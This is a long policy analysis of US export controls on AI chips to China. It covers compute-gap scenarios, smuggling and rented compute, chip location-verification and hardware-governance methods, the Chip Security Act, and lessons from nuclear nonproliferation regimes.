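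Chinese firms' market share can rise because they sell more chips or because one of the two governments keeps American chips out. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* puts the 2025 market at about 4 million AI chips, 2.36 million of them from Nvidia and AMD. If Chinese makers increased their 1.64 million by 83 percent, the growth TrendForce expects in high-end chips, and took 90 percent of sales, the whole market would shrink to about 3.3 million chips. The added Chinese chips would also be weaker than the American ones they replaced.

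DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, but will have only about 13 percent of the world market. Li's (2026) *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* reports that Nvidia still dominates the most demanding work inside China.

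### Smuggled and rented chips

The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. Brookings had called evasion marginal. If the Institute is right, China is evading the controls on a large scale, but Washington could also cut China's supply by more than two fifths by enforcing them.

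Smugglers bring in components as well as finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. This would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented computing made up more than a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a new model and puts the share in November at about a fifth. But rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they are more useful for training. They account for about a third of the computing that China could use to train the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was using roughly that much at the end of 2025.

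Washington has a good chance of closing this channel because it runs through few places. Three data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the rented supply.

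ChinaTalk measures how many months the November rule on rented chips delays Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of computing in large clusters. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of rented computing.

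BIS might stop much less. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. ByteDance's short-video business depends on recommendation systems, which the rule exempts. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, because a week after its release, Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang.

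### Training with less computing power

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips suggests. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, but finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives part of the explanation in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Advancing the frontier takes more and more computing power, but reaching a given level of capability takes less each year, so a follower needs less than the leader did. Chinese developers also practice distillation, training their own models on an American model's answers to many questions. American companies have recently cracked down on this.

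Followers can't get ahead this way, though. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that frontier developers need both efficient algorithms and raw computing power. Better methods also don't change the ratio of American to Chinese chips.

### Rhodium's scenarios, in years

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how that ratio might change under two American policies. Rhodium measures the compute gap by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

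Under the transactional policy, in which Chinese firms rent from the largest US cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7x in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5x, or to 3x if China also expands its own chip production.

Under robust enforcement, the administration and Congress crack down on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licenses. This doubles the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027. After that, the gap depends most on Chinese production. It reaches 17x in 2030 if production grows slowly and falls to 5x if production grows as fast as optimists expect. Rhodium thinks Washington needs to stop smuggling and unregulated renting under either policy.

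A ratio is easier to interpret as a delay. If American computing grows by the same factor every year, China has today what the United States had some time ago:

lag = ln(gap) ÷ ln(annual growth)

The annual growth rate here has to be assumed, and 2.5x is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, which implies that its yearly output will grow about 2.1x a year. If that continued, the installed total would eventually grow at the same rate. With slower growth, the same ratio represents a longer lead.

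| Scenario | Compute gap | Lag at 2.5x a year | Lag at 2.1x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7x | 2.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese production | 5x | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese production | 3x | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Enforcement, 2027 | 12x | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Enforcement, 2030, weak Chinese production | 17x | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
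| Enforcement, 2030, strong Chinese production | 5x | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

A strict policy combined with successful Chinese factories leaves the same gap in 2030 as a lenient policy combined with unsuccessful ones. Epoch AI's forecasts make success look unlikely, since even its optimistic case leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia. This comparison is rough because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, though Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the computing power Chinese chipmakers produce.

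The table also overstates how far behind Chinese models would be. If the computing needed for a given result falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and developers in both countries know the same methods, effective computing power grows tenfold a year (2.5 × 4). A 7x gap then amounts to a lag of about 10 months, and a 12x gap to about 13. Those lags are much closer to the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports, and copying from American models could account for the remaining difference.

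### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang and others argue that tighter controls only push China toward self-reliance sooner. The Cipher Brief says the controls have gained time but have also produced a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. Jordamøn especially blames the reversals in American policy for convincing Chinese planners that they needed their own supply.

Chinese companies' purchases provide some evidence of this. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth, according to a broker cited by Hindustan Times. The newspaper expects Alibaba to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary because of the November rule.

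But Beijing wanted a chip industry long before October 2022. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, and the third, worth $47.5 billion, continued that policy on a larger scale. Beijing also turned away the H200 when Washington finally allowed its export. The controls may still have made a difference, since by then Chinese officials had had more than three years to learn from them. But the refusal suggests that selling China more chips now would not persuade Beijing to give up on building its own.

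The two sides are partly talking about different controls. When Washington bans exports of finished chips to China, Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those customers find faults in Huawei's software, which helps Huawei fix them. When Washington restricts lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, it limits what Huawei can make. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the restrictions on machines and memory. A government that wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking as much as possible might therefore sell the chips and withhold the machines, though Chinese developers would then have more computing power in the meantime.

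Chinese engineers also focus on areas where the controls are weakest. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines that join the layers are outside the American controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. But Huawei does not expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia is likely to stack denser circuits two years earlier.

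The export controls have probably made Chinese companies switch to domestic chips sooner and kept those chips worse than they would otherwise have been. The switch may outlast the controls, because a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia.

### Slowing China and bargaining with it

The controls slow China as long as Chinese developers have fewer chips than they could use. The controls give Washington bargaining power only if Beijing also wants the chips Washington could release, expects to keep getting them, and faces a long wait for anything as good.

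Rhodium's scenarios give a rough idea of what relief could be worth, because the transactional policy is a form of relief. At 2.5x annual growth, moving from enforcement to the transactional policy would cut China's lag by about seven months in 2027. In 2030, it would cut the lag by 16 months if Chinese production is weak and by about seven if it is strong. On these figures, the controls would still be worth trading in 2030.

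Beijing probably values relief less than this, for the same reasons it limited purchases of the H200. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 50% chance that relief will last and think the harm to Chinese chipmakers cancels half the benefit. Seven months would then be worth only 1.75 months to them (7 × 0.5 × 0.5).

China could also be far behind and still have little to fear from another cutoff. If UBS is right and Chinese companies supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, a complete ban on American chips would affect only the remaining tenth. Those might be the best chips, which developers want for training their leading models. But Beijing could decide that relying on its own chips was worth being a year or two behind instead of a few months.

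Chinese companies feel the shortage more directly. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Large companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Beijing could let in H200s that are reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

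If these companies can influence Beijing, American leverage may be strongest in 2027, while the November rule hurts and CXMT is still struggling to make HBM. But if CXMT keeps struggling, the gap will grow and relief from the controls will be worth more in 2030, so an American negotiator who waits is betting that CXMT's HBM yields will stay low.

### Why dispersed chips are harder to verify

Chinese computing may become harder to inspect while the US government waits. In November 2026, three large buildings held most of the overseas computing that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might now lease computing for Chinese firms in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Others may rent in Virginia, or keep each site below the size at which the rule applies.

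If Chinese firms split the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts into clusters of about 760 H100s each, the chips would fill nearly 1,600 sites. Inspectors making 50 visits a year could visit each of three large data centers 16 times, but only 3 percent of the small sites. Chinese firms would not go that far, because a cluster that small can't train a leading model, and linking many of them over long distances slows training. Dispersal would therefore hide the number of chips China has better than it would hide a large training run.

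Inspectors still need an accurate total to know whether any chips are missing. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China has very roughly 6 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors couldn't account for 5 percent of them, 300,000 would be missing. Someone who brought those together could reach the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. The chips would then draw about 210 megawatts, so intelligence agencies might well notice. But every year of smuggling adds chips with false papers, and some of them will still be running when an agreement takes effect.

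Chinese-made chips are harder for outsiders to count. Nvidia's sales records show where its chips went, at least to the first buyer, but only Huawei and SMIC know exactly how many Ascend chips exist. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and the top of its range is 6 percent. If Nvidia's output is as estimated, the gap between those two figures is about half a million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, which would be fairly simple because so few factories make them, but Beijing would have to let them in. The longer China makes its own chips without inspection, the more inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records to work out how many it has.

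### Could a short lead be decisive?

A lead of a few months may matter more if AI starts to improve itself. Companies already use AI to some extent to help build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium thinks that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may be able to soon. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its lead before that happens. Huang and his allies see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

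Suppose automated researchers make as much progress in one month as people now make in six. A country that had them seven months before its rival would gain the equivalent of three and a half years of progress at today's pace in that time. Chips would also matter more, because the researchers would run on them. A country with twelve times as many chips could run up to twelve times as many researchers. A follower could no longer learn much from the leader's models if the leader kept the best ones to itself.

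This depends on progress staying fast once it speeds up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if experiments take weeks however clever the researcher is, the leader will slow down and the follower will catch up much as it does now. Nobody has yet observed full self-improvement, so there isn't much evidence for either view.

The belief alone could change what the chips are worth in a negotiation. If Beijing came to expect a decisive lead, it would probably stop turning away H200s and want every chip it could get. Washington would be less willing than ever to sell them if it expected the same.

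## Can the tools that police chip exports also verify an agreement?

Some of the tools that inspectors would need to check an AI agreement may be available early, because the US government wants them for catching smugglers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that checks where its chips are. Congress is close to requiring similar location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. Inspectors would also want to know where chips are, but they would have to prove different things, and prove them to a government that distrusts Nvidia.

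### How a chip can show where it is

In the cheapest form of location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

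If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since the owner can deliberately delay the signal. Ordinary internet traffic also takes detours, so the server has to allow some extra time, which a smuggler with a private, direct line can exploit. If the Singapore server accepted anything under 30 milliseconds, a chip on Hainan could pass. A cheat could also take over the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest registering each chip to a site and placing many servers near the most likely smuggling routes. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million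 and the servers at most $12.5 million a year, very little compared with the price of the chips.

The method cannot locate a chip that is switched off or still in its crate. It can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building, and it doesn't show who is using the chip or for what purpose.

Export enforcement requires showing only that a chip is outside China. An agreement would require confirming that a chip is at a declared site inside China, so some of the servers would have to be in China too. The Chinese government could then tamper with them unless they were somewhere it could not enter, such as an embassy.

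### Ten methods that could be ready in a year

Avellar is an independent researcher and Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They looked for methods that could be used to enforce export controls within about a year, and sorted ten of them by whether they check a chip's location, user or use. Their effectiveness ratings are based on their own judgment, not tests.

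| What it checks | Rated high | Rated medium | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | On-site inspections; short-notice requests to send in a chip; reply-time checks | Remote video inspections; video tours directed by an auditor | Tracing export documents |
| User | None | Background checks on buyers; audits of those checks | None |
| Use | None | Audits of how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer | Comparing the stated use with the customer's business |

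Only methods for checking location get the top rating, while an agreement on training runs would depend mostly on checking use.

Inspectors can be fooled even when they visit a site. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men put out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment works.

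Asking owners to send in chips avoids some of that trouble. The inspecting body picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby office. If 5 percent of the declared chips had gone missing, a request for 60 of them would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The test covers only declared chips. In the American version, the office would be a US embassy or consulate, but an international body could run the same test.

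The cloud audit comes closest to what an agreement would need. To estimate the total operations, an auditor multiplies the number of chips a customer rented by their useful speed and the time they ran. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H200s running for 30 days perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the illustrative limit. But a customer could split the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share records. The method also relies on a cloud company that keeps its own billing records and has no stake in the training run. When a Chinese developer trains in its own data center, there is no such company to audit.

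Avellar and Grunewald say that these methods could also help monitor future international agreements, and that export enforcement is a chance to test them. That is reasonable for the techniques, but in their design BIS officials, exporters or BIS-accredited auditors do the checking, and China would not accept any of them as neutral.

### What export rules assume

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares what policymakers expect of chips with what engineers can build. Export rules assume that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and for what, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop buyers from renting the same computing power or pooling weaker chips. Ansari finds that the controls provide none of these abilities. The 2026 rules add reporting and customer screening, but both still depend heavily on what companies declare.

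His taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce limits, and rates how close each is to use. Location checks by software need more engineering but no basic research. Several of the mechanisms that a treaty would need most are further off:

- On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were built for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them.
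- Proof of training would have a developer save copies of a model as it learns, so that inspectors could re-run parts of the process and confirm that the records are genuine.
- Hardware off-switches would stop a chip that lacked a current license.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If work began now, they would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. He thinks that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough to impose them. Both ranges are rough. An early agreement could rely on physical inspection instead, which he rates as ready for use and well suited to a treaty.

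Under an agreement, the opponent is a government rather than a smuggler. A smuggler might alter a chip's software or relabel it, but a government has laboratories that can open a chip and extract its key. Ansari points out that this has to be done one chip at a time, so it would be impractical for thousands of chips. He worries more about a government planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. He concludes that chips under an agreement need to show evidence of tampering but do not have to be tamper-proof.

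### China summons Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

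Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that chips should never have kill switches, because hackers would find and use them. Chinese state media said Nvidia had to prove that its chips were safe. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to suspend work on it.

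The regulator's announcement included no technical evidence, but the lawmakers' calls were real. A bill introduced that May would have required chipmakers to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, who backed the bill, had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

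Nvidia's later conduct has probably not reassured Beijing. Its location software, Fleet Intelligence, was originally optional but is now compulsory for some customers. The customer installs the software and anyone can read its code, so it is not a hidden backdoor. But it reports to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software monitors a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

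The episode is weaker evidence about mutual verification. China also had a commercial reason to keep the H20 out, and a security complaint was a convenient way to do it. Nobody had offered Chinese engineers a part in designing the check, or the right to run it on American chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the May 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The House committee on competition with China presented it as a location-verification law, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, but the text is looser than that. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including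 periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an expected audit.

Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill does not require a remote shut-off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which analyzes a draft of the bill, says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

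The American chip industry's trade group opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when asked about this.

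In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, to the annual defense package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

In July, Beijing had denounced the plan to attach the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint covered the whole package, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing views tracking in particular. In November, Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry had called the rule on rented chips "long-arm jurisdiction". The ministry could make the same objection to an American law that still applies to a chip once it is in a Malaysian data center.

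### From an imposed check to a shared one

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, summed it up as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under a mutual agreement, both governments would help design the check and apply it to their own chips.

| | Check on exported chips | Check under a mutual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Control of keys and software | The American chipmaker | Shared, so that neither side can change them alone |
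| Access to the results | The chipmaker and the US government | Both governments, or a body they both trust |
| Chips covered | American chips abroad | Advanced chips in both countries |
| Use of the findings | Penalties for illegal exports | Judging compliance with the agreement |

Control of the software matters most to China. A chip accepts updates that carry its maker's digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key can change what the chip reports, or perhaps stop it from working. Engineers from both countries could examine the code and make the chip accept only updates signed by both countries. Ansari describes a related idea, in which chips would start a large training run only after several governments approved it, but nobody has built a prototype. A separate processor in a sealed case, running published code, might be easier for both sides to trust, but it also needs years of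 work.

The chips could report to a joint body that passed on only regional totals, which would limit what the inspected state reveals. A design that hid each chip's identity would reveal even less, but it would have to prevent one chip from reporting twice.

Verifying chips in the United States would be the hardest part to settle in Washington. The Chip Security Act covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and Nvidia's new requirement exempts neoclouds in the United States. Under a mutual agreement, Chinese officials would learn roughly how much computing power American companies have and where it is. The software might be easy to extend to those companies, since many own the same chips, but they would not gain an export license by accepting it.

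Finally, China would want a guarantee that inspectors' findings would not lead to export penalties. The Act would undermine such a guarantee by requiring chipmakers to tell the Commerce Department about diverted chips. If Nvidia helped run a joint system and detected a smuggled B200 in Shanghai, it might have a legal duty to report it. Congress would have to write an exception, which would give up some of the enforcement the law is meant to provide.

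### Chips made in China

Nvidia can build a key into its own chips and update their software, but it cannot do this for Huawei's chips, and Congress cannot order Huawei to do so. Nvidia's tools therefore cover less of China's computing as Chinese companies switch to domestic chips. They would also miss many American chips already in China, since the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to connect it to a system that reports its location.

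Huawei could add its own location checks if Beijing told it to. American inspectors would then have to trust keys made in a Chinese factory, which could produce a second, unregistered batch of chips or give two chips the same identity. Inspectors could reduce this risk by counting chips at the factory and taking random ones apart to compare them with the agreed design. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about Nvidia's chips in American data centers.

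The simpler methods don't depend on who made the chip. An inspector can count Huawei servers, film them or ask for a random sample as easily as with Nvidia servers. Power meters also work on both, although they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

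## What happened when suppliers withheld technology from states that refused inspection?

Governments tied trade to inspection decades before AI chips were exported. Countries that wanted foreign reactors had to let inspectors account for the fuel. The chemical weapons treaty cut part of the chemical trade with countries that didn't join. In 2015, Iran accepted unusually thorough inspection to get sanctions lifted. But India built nuclear weapons even though it went without most foreign nuclear supplies for about three decades.

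### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, combined denial, inspection and reward. Under Article III of the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a member without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards consist mainly of the state reporting how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and inspectors checking those reports with measurements, seals and cameras. Article III also forbids every member to supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. As a reward, Article IV lets members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to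 the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.

A state could therefore end its exclusion by admitting inspectors. It didn't have to rely on one president's promise of relief, because every exporter in the treaty had made the same commitment. Many governments also received protection that the treaty's text doesn't mention. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union each protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without their own nuclear weapons if they were certain of that protection.

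The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. Article IX defines these as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China first tested a bomb in 1964, so it joined in 1992 as one of the five, and it has opened only a few civilian plants of its own choosing to the IAEA. If Washington asked China to accept inspection of its data centers as Brazil does of its reactors, it would be asking China to give up for AI an exemption it has in the nuclear field. Washington also could not offer China the military protection it offered West Germany and Japan.

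### India's test and the suppliers' quarrel

India, which never signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. According to Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), the reactor had no safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed on the sale before the IAEA existed. That July, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his staff discussed bringing the main nuclear exporters together. The United States invited Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

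The suppliers argued mainly about how much inspection to demand. The NPT's condition for supply covered only the nuclear material involved in each sale, so a country outside the treaty could buy a safeguarded reactor and run a weapons program nearby with its own equipment. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of every nuclear facility in the buying country. France refused. It had not joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and it could block the others because Kissinger had promised the French foreign minister that the group would decide by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Britain explored a compromise it called "contamination", which would extend safeguards to any facility that safeguarded material passed through, but the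 Americans doubted that it would work.

The United States accepted what the National Security Archive describes as a "lowest common denominator" because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to take part without France. The suppliers published guidelines in 1978 that left out full-scope safeguards, and did not hold another full meeting until March 1991.

Pakistan exploited gaps in export controls. The Carter administration had concentrated on stopping plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and it got France to cancel one that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan enriched uranium instead. A. Q. Khan, who led that effort, had obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO, and he bought parts from its suppliers. Many of these parts were ordinary industrial goods that no country controlled.

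By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. These devices control the power supply of elevators and many other machines, and a few types run at frequencies high enough for centrifuges. In October 1978 Britain decided to control them and began asking 11 other governments to do the same, five whose companies made inverters and six whose companies might. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group would probably have coordinated controls on such goods if it had kept meeting. Huawei's use of bonding machines that American rules don't cover is a similar problem, though Washington can change its own rules within weeks.

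### Comprehensive safeguards from 1992

The Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992. By then inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons program, the Cold War was over, and France had decided to join the NPT. France's decision also removed a practical obstacle, because once every supplier belonged to the treaty, the rule would not block trade between them. The suppliers allowed exceptions for safety and for existing contracts. They also agreed on controls for dual-use goods such as inverters, and on a way to tell each other when they had refused a license, so that a buyer could not simply try the next country. NPT members endorsed the full-scope rule in 1995, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history.

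It is hard to show that the rule made any state accept inspection. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil agreed to open all their nuclear facilities in 1991, the year before suppliers adopted it. They were already under some pressure because the United States had adopted its own version in 1978, but political changes at home probably mattered more. South Africa was dismantling apartheid, and civilians had replaced military governments in Argentina and Brazil. India, Pakistan and Israel continued to refuse.

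According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Russia tested the Nuclear Suppliers Group's credibility by exporting nuclear equipment to India, and China later did the same with Pakistan, although neither buyer had full-scope safeguards. China has therefore seen, as a seller, how a powerful supplier can get around an agreement to withhold technology.

### India's exemption in 2008

The United States stopped nuclear exports to India a few years after India's 1974 nuclear test and urged other countries to do the same. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In July 2005, President George W. Bush announced that he would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The United States wanted closer relations with a growing power that could balance China, and India wanted fuel because it mined too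 little uranium to keep its reactors running at full capacity.

On 6 September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the full-scope rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had promised:

- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and accept safeguards there, including the broader inspection powers of an Additional Protocol;
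- not to sell technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to countries that lacked it, and to adopt the group's export rules;
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

In return, members could sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for the inspected plants, though they still had to show restraint in selling the most sensitive technology. A member that thought India had broken its commitments could call for consultations, but the text contains no provision for cutting off trade automatically.

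India had refused full-scope safeguards for more than thirty years because they would have required it to give up its nuclear weapons. The 2008 terms let it keep them and choose which plants to open to inspection. It eventually put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and left eight outside. The Indian government called the 2008 outcome a "clean waiver" (Embassy of India, 2008). New Zealand said that it and others had pressed for the strongest possible safeguards before accepting the consensus (Scoop).

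Critics thought the suppliers had received very little in return. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The women's peace organization WILPF objected that it did not limit India's production of weapons or weapons material. Imports could even help the weapons program, since each ton of foreign uranium burned in a civilian reactor freed a ton of India's own for other uses. Inspectors did gain access to plants they could not enter before, but the long denial of technology had failed to achieve its original purpose.

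Of all the targets of nuclear denial, India comes closest to China's position, because it was strong enough to wait. By 2008 the suppliers had stopped trying to prevent India from building weapons, so they could accept eight uninspected reactors. China might similarly offer to open its commercial data centers and keep its military ones closed, but this would be much less useful for AI. An agreement that limited training runs would fail if China could carry out a forbidden run in an uninspected building. India was also short of uranium, which its engineers could not manufacture, while China can hope to make better chips.

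### A cartel of rivals

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, though they disagreed about most other things. Coe and Vaynman, whose model of inspection and security is described above, explain why in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Earlier scholars had described it as one or the other. In their account, a few states would build weapons whatever the others did, and only coercion could stop them, but the superpowers could coerce those few only because most states complied voluntarily.

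An invented example shows how coercion and persuasion fit together. Suppose that stopping one determined state takes 10 units of effort, and that each superpower would spend up to 100 units to keep the number of nuclear powers low. One superpower acting alone would stop up to ten states, and two sharing the effort would stop up to twenty. If thirty states wanted weapons, stopping them all would take 300 units, which is more than the two would spend together, so neither would try. The treaty therefore has to persuade at least ten of them with reactors, security guarantees or the prospect that their neighbors will also abstain.

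The superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly because, if Washington punished a country for its nuclear program and Moscow did not, Moscow could win that country over. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to cooperate to their experience with allies that had acquired nuclear weapons. France became harder for Washington to control, as did China for Moscow. Coe and Vaynman support their theory with archival documents and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or obey the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

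In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation of why the superpowers colluded. He argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the two cooperated because each could now destroy the other. His objection does not challenge the benefits of collusion. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks whether China will want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Recent work is fairly pessimistic about American power to prevent proliferation. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) think US policy is becoming less effective as the balance of power worsens, and according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, great-power competition is eroding the whole system.

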